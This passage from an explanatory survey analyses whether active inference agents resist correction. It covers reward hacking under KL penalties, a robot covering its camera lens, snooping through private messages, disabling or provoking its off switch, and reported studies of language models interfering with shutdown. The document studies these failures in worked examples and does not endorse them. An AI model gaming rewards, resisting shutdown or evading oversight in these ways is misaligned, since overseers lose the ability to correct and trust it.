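| Strength of the penalty, λ | Good answers | Exploits | Average reward | Average true value |
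|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.17 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 27.5% | 1.75 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 99.1% | 5.95 | 0.007 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, but the true value rises and then falls. The model matches its target exactly in every row, but in the last row that target consists almost entirely of exploits.

Researchers have seen the same pattern in real models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to decline once a model had moved too far from its base model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty yields more reward at a given distance from the base model but no more true value. In practice, the penalty's effect often differs little from that of stopping training early.

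Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target from the problem of reaching it, and note that distribution collapse would occur even with a perfect reward. The penalty keeps the model's texts fluent and varied, but they do not claim that it corrects a bad reward. They acknowledge that reward models remain imperfect and that language models can exploit the errors.

### When extreme errors are common

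Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail much more completely. They treat the reward as the sum of the true value and an error, and consider how often the base model produces very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

For example, suppose the error in one of the base model's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t². A tuned model could raise its average reward by at least 10 by producing errors above t with probability 10/t. Its KL divergence from the base model would be about 0.08 nats if t were 1,000, and only 0.00015 if t were a million. The model could therefore gain the extra reward while behaving almost exactly like the base model and giving answers that are no more useful on average. The same method works for any gain in reward. If the probability of exceeding t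 were exp(−t) instead, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The example in the table does not meet these conditions, because the large error occurs only in worthless answers and no answer has a true value above 2.

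Another of their theorems applies to the white paper's suggestion that an active inference agent settles for good enough. It covers an agent that chooses at random among the options that score above a threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of the true values and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with them, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error, and the average true value falls back to what it would have been without any selection. Settling for an acceptable score therefore offers little protection if the standard is high and most of the options that meet it do so because of errors in their scores.

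Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most tests, although one test with random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13 nats. The catastrophic failure therefore seems unlikely for these reward models, but they were small, and future ones may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why this kind of tuning has worked.

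### How far the comparison holds

Tuning a language model and minimising risk in active inference both reduce the divergence of what the agent produces from a fixed target distribution, measured in the same direction. The results for language models are therefore evidence against any claim that matching a distribution corrects for a badly chosen target, although the two methods build their targets differently.

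A preference prior over a finite list of outcomes limits how much an agent can gain from an error. No probability exceeds 1, so no log-preference exceeds 0, and no outcome can look enormously better than a satisfactory one. This rules out the heavy-tailed failure in its extreme form. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents it, so designers of reward-based agents can get the same protection by capping the reward. A cap would not help in the example with the three kinds of answer, where a reward of only 6 made exploits dominate.

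Language models are better protected in another respect. Their target includes the base model, which learned from human-written text and so favours ordinary ways of doing things, whereas a preference prior only concerns outcomes. Suppose a model of how human cleaners behave gave covering the lens a probability of 1 in 10,000. Penalising departures from this model with a λ of 1 would add 9.2 nats to the score for covering the lens, far more than the 0.031 nats by which that plan beats cleaning. An active inference designer could add such a penalty through the prior over plans, but the protection would then come from the model of human behaviour, which a reward maximiser could also use.

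Even this protection may weaken in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in 2024 that a KL penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. The imitator is uncertain what the person would do in a new situation, so it may give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gave a probability of 1 in 20 to covering a new kind of lens, the penalty would fall from 9.2 nats to 3.0. That would still deter the robot in this example, but not an agent with more to gain from cheating.

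The comparison also leaves out information gain, because the tuning objective for language models has no such term. The results therefore provide no evidence about the small advantage that information gave honest cleaning.

### Uncertainty about the goal

Wen draws on Millidge's suggestion that well-calibrated uncertainty could prevent the failures caused by badly specified goals. An agent that also considers other goals its designer might have meant will avoid plans that would be terrible under some of them.

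A little doubt about what the designer wants can stop the cleaning robot from covering its lens. Suppose the robot is unsure whether she cares about the room or the camera image, and averages the expected free energy of each plan over the two possibilities. Cleaning scores 0.041 in either case. Covering the lens scores 4.6 if she cares about the room and 0.010 if she cares about the image. If the robot gives the room a probability of only 0.01, covering the lens has an average score of 0.056, so the robot cleans. It covers the lens only if that probability falls below about 0.007. The threshold is this low because covering the lens is only slightly better than cleaning if she cares about the image, but much worse if she cares about the room.

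A reward maximiser can use the same method by averaging over possible reward functions. In this example, it cleans as long as it gives the room a probability above 0.05. The free energy minimiser therefore needs less doubt, because cleaning also earns it credit for information, but both robots behave well if they are even moderately unsure. Most of the benefit comes from the uncertainty rather than the choice between rewards and preferences.

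In the standard active inference design, the agent has uncertain beliefs about hidden states and sometimes about its model, but its preference prior is a fixed set of numbers. To make the agent uncertain about its goals, a designer has to add a list of possible goals, a probability for each, a rule for learning which one is right, and a way to compare them. The comparison matters because a goal with very sharp preferences can dominate the average. An outcome with a preference of one in a billion scores 20.7 nats, even if the designer never meant to mark it as a disaster.

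The robot's list of possible goals must also include the right one, or something close to it. If the robot is uncertain only about which of two cameras the designer cares about, it can cover both. Calibration does not solve this, because a robot can spread its confidence sensibly over a list of wrong goals.

A robot that learns its goal from people also needs an accurate model of how they give feedback. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the designer cares about the room being tidy or about the camera image looking tidy. She approves or disapproves of the result after looking at the image. A poster happens to block the lens while the room is untidy, and she approves because the image looks tidy. If the robot wrongly assumes that she can see the room itself, it might give her approval a probability of 0.9 if she cares about the image and 0.1 if she cares about the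 room. After three such approvals, a correct application of Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she cares about the room from 0.5 to 0.0014, and the robot starts covering the lens on purpose.

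## Information seeking, self-preservation and shutdown

Advocates of active inference expect their agents to accept correction, partly because correction can teach an agent what people want. An agent that minimises expected free energy looks for observations that reduce its uncertainty. If it is unsure what a person wants, her instructions and complaints can reduce that uncertainty. So can her decision to switch off a cleaning robot in the middle of a job, since she usually has a reason for doing so.

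*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) argues that reducing ambiguity matters most when a situation is new, so an AI assistant might begin by asking clarifying questions about a request. Once the agent knows enough, the risk term keeps it away from outcomes to which its preference prior assigns low probability. The paper describes such agents as "naturally curious about and cautious with other agents". Wen likewise says the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility.

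This argument works only if the agent prefers learning from the person to learning in other ways, and if being corrected scores better than avoiding correction. The formula for expected free energy doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Information from any source

Suppose the robot does not know whether its owner wants the papers on her desk thrown away, and gives each answer a probability of one half. It can ask her, but she is busy and answers correctly only 90 per cent of the time, so asking yields 0.37 nats of information. Reading her private messages would reveal the answer with 99 per cent accuracy and yield 0.64 nats, so the robot reads them if its preferences don't cover privacy.

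A weak preference is enough to prevent this. If the designer assigns more than 0.57 to the messages staying private, asking has the lower expected free energy. But if the messages would settle ten unrelated questions of this kind at once, she would need to assign about 0.94. The right figure therefore depends on how much the robot could learn by snooping, which the designer may not know when she sets it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* acknowledges another risk, that agents may use a good model of a person to manipulate or deceive her, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive her for her own good.

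Exploration can do permanent damage. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a reward-based agent certain to approach the best possible performance in any environment must keep trying everything, unless it can count on near-perfect rewards forever. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, then eventually either happens or becomes impossible. The theorem does not cover active inference agents, which stop investigating a question once they have answered it and also weigh what they would learn against their preferences. But a single test can still cause harm, for instance if a robot opens a gas valve to see whether it works.

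Some researchers who use free energy for safety treat curiosity as a hazard. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose gatekeepers, separate programs that score an agent's plans by free energy and take control when the risk is too high. The researchers suggest using the free energy of the future in safety-critical settings, because it discourages exploration, and expected free energy in fields such as research and the arts, where exploring is useful or mistakes do little harm.

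### A preference for staying on

An off switch gives a simple test of whether an agent accepts correction. Suppose the robot's preferences concern only whether it is running, and its owner will press the switch half the time unless the robot disables it. A robot that is off cannot observe anything, so the designer places the preferences on the state itself. We can take the ambiguity to be zero, so that expected free energy equals the risk. If the preference prior gives "running" a probability of 0.99, the scores are

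G(allow) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

G(disable) = ln(1/0.99) = 0.01

The robot disables the switch, even though the objective gives it full credit for the information a press would provide. Without that credit, allowing the press would score 2.31. The credit is 0.69 nats, the most information a yes-or-no event can provide, so it can't outweigh a strong preference for running.

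| Preference for running | Chance that the owner presses | G if the robot allows it | G if the robot disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |

If the same robot has equal preferences for the switch being pressed and not being pressed, it leaves the switch alone. Only the preference prior has changed, so the robot's corrigibility comes from that prior. Even then, it behaves well only if the owner presses the switch about half the time. If she would press it only 10 per cent of the time, the robot could lower its score from 0.37 to 0 by making her more likely to press it, for example by breaking a vase.

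This happens because a divergence objective treats equal preferences for running and being off as a distribution to match. A reward maximiser with equal rewards for the two states would have no reason to prevent or provoke a press of the shutdown button. To make an active inference agent indifferent in the same way, the designer has to exclude whether it is running from the risk term.

The objective does make the robot somewhat more tolerant of the switch. If the owner is 50 per cent likely to press it, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as its preference for running is below 0.8. A reward maximiser with the log-preference as its reward disables the switch when that preference is above 0.5. The difference shrinks as a press becomes more likely. The robot's limit falls to 0.59 if the owner is 90 per cent likely to press, and to 0.5, the same as the reward maximiser's, if she is certain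 to.

Curiosity can also give the robot a reason to stay on, because the robot learns nothing while it is off. Suppose it has even preferences and an even chance of being switched off, and expects to learn about other things if it keeps running. If it allows the press, it loses half of that information on average. It therefore disables the switch if it expects to learn more than 1.39 nats, the information in the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions.

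Other researchers have found the same two failures in agents that do not use free energy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that an agent have no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises three theorems by Thornley, according to which agents that satisfy seemingly modest conditions on rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

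Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making use of the second failure by building agents whose goal is to be shut down. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of harming people. They consider the objection that it might manipulate people into switching it off, but argue that this problem is not so serious because an agent with access to its own off-button would push it. The robot that breaks a vase has no such button, so it has to get its owner to switch it off.

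### Survival as a means

The robot may disable its off switch even if its designer gives it preferences only about its work and none about running, because it can't clean while it is off. Suppose it prefers a tidy room to an untidy one by 0.99 to 0.01, cleaning succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the room stays untidy if its owner switches it off. Disabling the switch then has an expected free energy of 0.04. Leaving the switch working, with an even chance that the owner presses it, lowers the probability of a tidy room to 0.475 and raises the expected free energy to 1.73, so the robot disables the switch.

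Safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of the same means, such as surviving or acquiring resources, to serve very different goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes it from treating self-preservation as an end in itself, as the robot with a 0.99 preference for running does.

Roman Leventov, who defended the free energy principle against Byrnes, equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy in his 2022 post *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*. He reasons that active inference does not fix how far ahead an agent should minimise expected free energy, and that the natural choice is the agent's whole lifetime, which for a machine could be indefinite. The agent can then keep improving its score by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably.

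This is too strong as a general claim, because the robot with even preferences also minimises expected free energy but lets its owner switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar objection to the usual argument for instrumental convergence. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together, so predicting self-preservation requires knowing the agent's goals and how much weight each has.

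For example, the designer could assign a probability of 0.99 to leaving the switch intact and 0.01 to disabling it. Disabling it would then carry an extra penalty of 4.6 nats, more than the 1.69 nats the robot would gain, so the robot would leave the switch alone. It might still lock the door to keep its owner away from the switch, since the new preference does not cover doors.

Leventov's point about long horizons still matters here, because a safeguard that works for a robot planning one day ahead can fail when the same robot plans for longer. If pressing the switch would stop three days of cleaning instead of one, and the robot adds up its daily scores, disabling the switch gains about 5.1 nats. This exceeds the penalty of 4.6 nats unless the designer applies the penalty again for each day the switch stays disabled.

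Designers of reward-based agents can also add safeguards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any reward function so that the agent has no instrumental incentive to protect its current goal. The resulting goal is corrigible unless the original one valued self-preservation for its own sake.

Leventov has a more speculative worry that an advanced agent, if it holds a prior belief that it is a free energy minimiser, might sometimes act on that belief in preference to the priors its designers added for safety. It might pick up the belief by reading papers on active inference. He also suggests, without developing the idea, a machine that could perceive the world only by talking to people. Such a machine would have fewer chances to probe intrusively, but it could still manipulate the people it talked to.

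Wen also expects instrumental convergence. He predicts that his agents will develop common strategies for minimising free energy, including managing resources, preserving themselves and bargaining with one another based on their reputations. He writes that these behaviours "emerge naturally from Active Inference principles rather than explicit programming".

Wen describes one form of self-preservation that is especially hard to reconcile with his claim about corrigibility. He expects agents to maintain their stability through "strategic uncertainty calibration and conservative updates". An agent that updates its beliefs conservatively responds weakly to correction, and one that adjusts its stated uncertainty strategically may mislead the people who rely on it. Wen hopes to contain such behaviour with two safeguards added to the objective, a requirement that agents state their instrumental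 goals in plain language and records that people can audit.

### The off-switch game

A different approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want and lets it treat their use of the off switch as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how much she would value the plan.

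Suppose the robot plans to throw away the papers on its owner's desk. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she would be glad, with a utility of 1, and a 0.3 chance that she would be sorry, with a utility of −1. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and switching itself off has a utility of 0. If the robot waits and she judges correctly, she allows the plan only when it is good, so the expected utility is 0.7. The robot waits because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good.

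Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives if she is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad for her. But this depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about her interests. If it treats whether she presses the off switch as a coin toss, waiting has an expected utility of only 0.2 and the robot acts at once.

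When the owner makes mistakes, the robot has to compare her judgement with its own. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 − e, so the robot waits only if she errs less than 30 per cent of the time, which is its own chance of being wrong if it acts. If it were 95 per cent sure that its plan was good, it would tolerate an error rate of only 5 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise explains deference by how confident the agent is in itself and in the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

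Two later papers add conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even agents with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that has seen a fire its owner doesn't know about might reasonably think she would not switch it off if she knew.

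An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

They also acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. In the example with the papers, suppose the owner errs 10 per cent of the time and her messages reveal her wishes with 99 per cent accuracy. Waiting is then worth 0.60, while disabling the switch and reading the messages is worth 0.69. Placing extra value on information would make this second option more attractive to an active inference agent.

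### An active inference version

An active inference version of the game would need several things that the standard method does not supply. The robot would have to treat what its owner wants as a hidden state and be uncertain about it. It would also need a model of how that state affects her decisions, including her mistakes. Its preferences would have to be about whether she gets what she wants, not whether it is running. If she corrected it by speaking, its planner would also have to branch on what she said, as in sophisticated inference.

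The example with the papers takes this form if preferences are proportional to the exponential of utility. With a temperature of 1, the preferences are 0.67 for a glad owner, 0.24 for no change and 0.09 for a sorry owner. The robot sees clearly which of these occurs, so there is no ambiguity.

| Option | Expected utility | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Wait, with an owner who judges correctly | 0.7 | 0.10 |
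| Wait, with an owner who presses at random | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 1.41 |

The free energy minimiser and the reward maximiser both defer to an owner who judges correctly. The free energy minimiser also defers to an owner who presses the off switch at random, because random presses make the outcomes more varied and bring them closer to the preference prior. It would tolerate a faulty switch for the same reason, so this deference doesn't come from respect for her judgement. If the designer halves the temperature, the free energy minimiser still waits for a competent owner but overrides a random one, as the reward maximiser does. The deference that matters comes from uncertainty about the owner's wishes and trust in her decisions, and either kind of agent can have both.

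No published active inference model of the off-switch game seems to exist. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* comes closest, but its proposal is conceptual, and the agents it requires have yet to be developed. Each agent would learn a model of a person's mind, including that person's preferences. The paper illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, using a robot whose only preference is that a person should come to little harm. The robot would learn to obey orders by seeing that disobedience causes harm, and to protect itself because it cannot prevent harm if it no longer exists.

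A robot that learns obedience in this way obeys only as long as it thinks disobeying would do more harm than obeying. The paper accepts that such agents would do what makes people better off even if those people "explicitly order otherwise", and suggests limiting the agents' powers until they understand people well enough. If a robot were ordered to shut down but expected to prevent more harm by staying on, it would have a reason to refuse, and its learned habit of protecting itself would also make it more likely to refuse.

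The paper's definition of harm also causes a problem. It measures harm to a person by how surprising her experiences are under her own model of the world, assuming that people's expectations are also their preferences. A robot could reduce harm in this sense by making her life monotonous, which is the dark room problem applied to the person instead of the agent.

An agent that learned its preferences from experience might also come to resist shutdown without anyone intending it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* proposes starting an agent with flat preferences over everything except harm and letting it learn the rest, on the grounds that active inference agents learn preferences by improving the fit of their models. But an agent only makes observations while it is running, so it would never record itself as off. Suppose the robot starts with imaginary counts of one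 day running and one day off, and adds each day it observes. After 98 days, its count would be 99 days running out of 100, and its preference for running would be 0.99. The robot in the earlier example disabled its switch when it had that preference.

The free energy principle does not correct this because, as Leventov accepts in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, it does not explain where preferences come from.

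### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have measured whether an active inference agent accepts shutdown, or correction that conflicts with its preferences. Wen has not run the tests he proposed.

Walters and colleagues tested a form of outside correction in 1,200 simulations of motorway traffic for each set-up. Every five steps, a vehicle's gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures and used free energy to estimate the risk. If the risk exceeded a threshold, the gatekeeper overrode the vehicle. Adding gatekeepers made the traffic safer by the researchers' measures. But the vehicles could not resist, so the experiment tested how well the gatekeepers judged risk, not whether an agent would let itself be corrected.

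*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes work by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave advanced language models a task in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task. The evidence on motives is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence as weakly positive. Both studies used artificial crises, and in one the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. Neither looked for subtler behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources long before a shutdown.

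These results don't carry over to active inference agents, but they suggest that a good test would give an agent subtle ways to avoid an interruption as well as an obvious one. The experimenter should also record attempts to provoke a shutdown. She could already test predictions from the equations. For example, if the switch has a 50% chance of being pressed and nothing else is at stake, an exact planner should begin to disable it once its preference for running rises above 0.8, and the reward maximiser once its preference rises above 0.5.

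## Whether people can read, predict and correct these agents

An experimenter can predict when an exact planner will start to disable its off switch, because the planner's choices follow from numbers she can look up. Advocates think this makes active inference agents easier to oversee than most current AI systems. If a person can read what an agent believes and prefers, she should be able to predict its behaviour and correct it by editing its preferences.

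### The tables in a small agent

*Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) defines the four tables that make up the generative model of an agent with a short list of states and observations. A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. C is the preference prior, and D is the agent's belief about the state before it observes anything.

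Suppose a cleaning robot with a camera and a microphone has to choose between vacuuming and waiting. Its designer might fill in the tables like this:

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| A: observations | The camera reads "tidy" with probability 0.9 in a tidy room and 0.1 in an untidy one. The microphone always reads "loud" when the robot vacuums and "quiet" when it waits. |
| B: transitions | Vacuuming makes an untidy room tidy with probability 0.9 and leaves a tidy room tidy. Waiting changes nothing. |
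| C: preferences | "Tidy" 0.8 and "untidy" 0.2; "quiet" 0.5 and "loud" 0.5. |
| D: initial beliefs | Tidy 0.3 and untidy 0.7. |

The robot's overseer can follow the planner's steps by hand. D and B give a probability of 0.93 that the room will be tidy if the robot vacuums and 0.3 if it waits. A then gives a probability that the camera will read "tidy", which is 0.84 for vacuuming and 0.34 for waiting. Comparing these forecasts with C gives a risk of 0.006 nats for vacuuming and 0.497 for waiting. For both plans, the microphone adds a risk of 0.693 and the noisy camera adds an ambiguity of 0.325. The expected free energy is therefore 1.02 for vacuuming and 1.52 for waiting. If the program multiplies the scores by 8 before converting them into probabilities, the robot vacuums with probability 0.98.

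Now suppose the overseer wants less noise at night. She can edit the preference for "quiet" and work out the effect before the robot moves:

| Preference for "quiet" | G if it vacuums | G if it waits | Probability of vacuuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 0.98 |
| 0.62 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.05 |

She doesn't have to retrain anything. The robot cannot resist the edit, because its tables contain no state for its own preferences and no action that would protect them. A more capable agent that modelled its overseer might plan to prevent an edit, for the same reason it might disable an off switch.

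To predict the robot, the overseer needs a record of its observations as well as the four tables, because its beliefs change with what it observes. If the camera reads "tidy" before the robot decides, its belief that the room is tidy rises from 0.3 to 0.79, and the daytime probability of vacuuming falls from 0.98 to 0.47. The overseer also needs the planner's settings, such as how many steps it looks ahead, the number by which it multiplies the scores and any prior over plans.

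With the same information, she could predict a reward maximiser just as well. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that the generative model has the same structure as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions in which the agent can't see the true state. Reward-maximising planners use the same A, B and D, but replace C with a table of rewards. If the rewards were the logarithms of the preferences above, the reward maximiser would stop vacuuming once the preference for "quiet" passed 0.67 instead of 0.62. It would be slightly easier to predict if it always took the best action instead of drawing one at random.

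### The case for transparency

Advocates usually compare active inference with neural networks that learn behaviour directly and have no such tables. In their white paper, Friston and colleagues call current systems "black boxes" and say users cannot tell how confident the systems are. They suggest that explicit models with discrete states would help people identify and measure bias.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, write that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", at least at one level, because anyone with access to the model has direct access to the agent's beliefs and how they change. The model's parts are explicitly labelled, so a user can read their contributions from its structure. But they assume that the user is fluent in such models. They propose an architecture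 and do not report an experiment.

A more recent paper, *Active Inference* (2026), uses the idea to diagnose unexpected behaviour. It argues that the cause lies in wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect model assumptions, because the agent's decision mechanism always optimises expected free energy. This would often be useful. For example, if the cleaning robot vacuumed every night, the overseer could look in C and find that nobody had changed the preference for "quiet" from its daytime value.

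However, the diagnosis leaves out errors in the calculation, which an overseer would not find by looking for a mistaken belief or a strange preference. With factorised beliefs, the robot in the gas example put the probability of a leak at 0.01, although its own model implied 0.47. A planner that searches only some of the possible plans may miss the best one. The cleaning robot will vacuum on about one night in twenty even with the edited preference, because it draws its actions at random.

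### Larger models

The robot's tables are easy to read because they describe only one uncertain fact. A model with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, so its B table has more than a million entries for each action. Designers can reduce this number by factorising the model. If each fact depends only on its own previous value and that of one other fact, each action needs only ten tables with 80 entries in total.

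A person can read 80 numbers but would find it harder to work out what they imply over a long plan. She would probably have to run the planner, which would give her a prediction but not necessarily a reason she could understand. This is part of why Wen considers numerical tables opaque in complex environments.

Learning can also make an agent harder to read. As *Prior preferences in active inference agents* describes, an agent can regularly update A and B from experience. The designer's labels still help if the agent only adjusts the probabilities of states she has named, but any states it adds itself have no labels. Swapping two states throughout A, B and D leaves every predicted observation unchanged, so nobody can tell from the data alone which one means "tidy". Someone has to work that out by studying when the agent uses each state, much as researchers do with the internal activity of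 neural networks.

Agents that process images usually replace A and B with neural networks, which removes most of the advantage. The preferences may still be a short list, but any that concern hidden states refer to patterns of numbers that the network has learned. Friston and colleagues hope that active inference will favour compact representations in which separate numbers track separate facts about the world. These would be easier to interpret, but a reward-trained agent could use them too.

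### Explanations in words

Albarracin and colleagues also propose an agent that explains itself. Their architecture has three levels. The first chooses actions. The second treats the first level's beliefs as data and controls what the agent attends to, and the third tracks where that attention is. A language model then translates this information into sentences. Albarracin and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Smith and co-workers, which could report its emotional states, as evidence that self-reports are possible.

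The translation reintroduces a black box, as they recognise, because nobody can easily check how the language model arrives at its sentences. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) audits an agent that tracks electricity demand, using German data, and chooses adjustments of up to 5 megawatts. A language model explains the agent's choices without access to the expected free energy scores that determined them.

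The paper gives three triggers for identifying possible failures of explanation. They rely on the agent's explicit belief, which records its best estimate and its uncertainty. The paper notes that any Bayesian filter with such a belief would support the same triggers, so the results do not depend on active inference.

### Wen's agents

Wen's design keeps the four components but writes each in natural language instead of numerical tables. He illustrates this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. A might include the statement that a diagonally symmetric grid should have matching elements on either side of the diagonal. B might include the statement that "rotate" turns a pattern 90 degrees clockwise, and D that most puzzles involve geometric transformations. C contains statements of value.

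A language model reads these sentences, interprets each observation and ranks the possible plans. It assesses free energy by reasoning in words about the formula's terms. For perception, it weighs complexity against accuracy, then separately considers the divergence from the posterior and the surprisal, and repeats both analyses until they agree. It compares plans in a similar way, using both readings of expected free energy.

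Wen arranges many such agents in layers, with human values in the outermost. Higher agents send preferences down, each with a degree of confidence. A confident preference acts like a firm command, while a less confident one leaves the lower agent free to respond to new evidence. Lower agents report their observations and errors back up. An agent can do a task itself, delegate it to one that has performed well before, or advertise it to specialists. Wen expects this structure to limit failures, because an error cannot spread beyond an agent without approval from a higher level, and several agents can check an important decision.

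Wen's sentences are easier to read than a million numbers, but the overseer of the vacuuming robot could not calculate its next action from them, as she could from its tables. The action would depend on how the language model interpreted the sentences, and that happens inside a neural network. If she added "avoid noise at night", she would not know how untidy the room had to be before the robot vacuumed anyway.

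The two forms of free energy are mathematically equal, so a disagreement between the two analyses would reveal a mistake. Agreement does not guarantee that either analysis is right, because the same language model produces both and could make the same mistake in each.

Friston and colleagues also question whether natural language can serve as a shared language for people and machines without modification. They point out that using reinforcement learning to find effective prompts for language models often produces strings that make no sense to people, and conclude that these models do not use or understand English as people do.

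Wen also warns that models trained to follow written principles may learn "safe-sounding" responses that have little to do with their behaviour, and this could happen to his agents too. He acknowledges that research on the internal workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language makes a system transparent, and that reasoning in language may add enough complexity to cancel the safety benefits. He suggests access controls and encryption to stop attackers from exploiting the agents' readable beliefs, but these would also limit who could inspect those beliefs.

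The design is conceptual, and Wen calls his predictions hypothetical. He proposes adding tests of mid-task feedback, preference drift and human-like reasoning to ARC. He also invites comparisons with reinforcement learning on the same measures. Measuring drift is especially important here because a high-level agent can create new agents with different preferences and beliefs when predictions keep failing. But none of the measures tests whether editing a preference changes behaviour in the way the person editing it expected.

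### Experiments on prediction and correction

Researchers on ordinary planning have asked people to predict what robots will do. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) compares an optimal planner with one that favours plans whose remaining steps a person can guess after seeing the first. Participants used a smartphone to drive a small robot while predicting and adapting to the actions of a larger autonomous one. The experimenters chose a balanced set of layouts based on an earlier online test, in which people had predicted the second planner more accurately in some layouts and the optimal planner more accurately in others. A planner built to be predictable therefore does not always make prediction easier, which is a good reason to test claims of predictability on people.

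Planners can also become more predictable without revealing their internal models. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes several methods that adjust an agent's behaviour to fit what an observer expects of its goals, plans or beliefs. Designers could add these methods to active inference agents or to reward maximisers.

The closest experiment to a test of correction is probably the one by Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*. They trained a neural network to control a humanoid robot's arms by minimising free energy. The robot learned four repeating movements and how often to switch from one to another. While it was moving, an experimenter held both its arms and tried to push it into a different movement.

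The network gives extra weight to one part of variational free energy:

F = w × complexity − accuracy

The larger w is, the more the robot's beliefs stay close to what it already expected instead of following what it senses. After training, Sawada and colleagues set w to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and measured the force the experimenter needed to redirect it. The robot resisted more as w increased. In preliminary trials with w above 0.1, it became so hard to redirect that the experimenter ended up following the robot. Below 0.01, its movements became noisy.

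They also tried to push the robot into switches it had not learned in training. They succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts with w at 0.01, and these switches took more force than the ones it had learned.

How readily the robot gave way depended on a number the designer chose, not on the objective, since the robot minimised free energy at every setting. Adjusting that number could help an overseer. But in the second experiment the robot resisted most when the person wanted something it had not learned to expect, and a person who needs to correct a robot may well want something unfamiliar.

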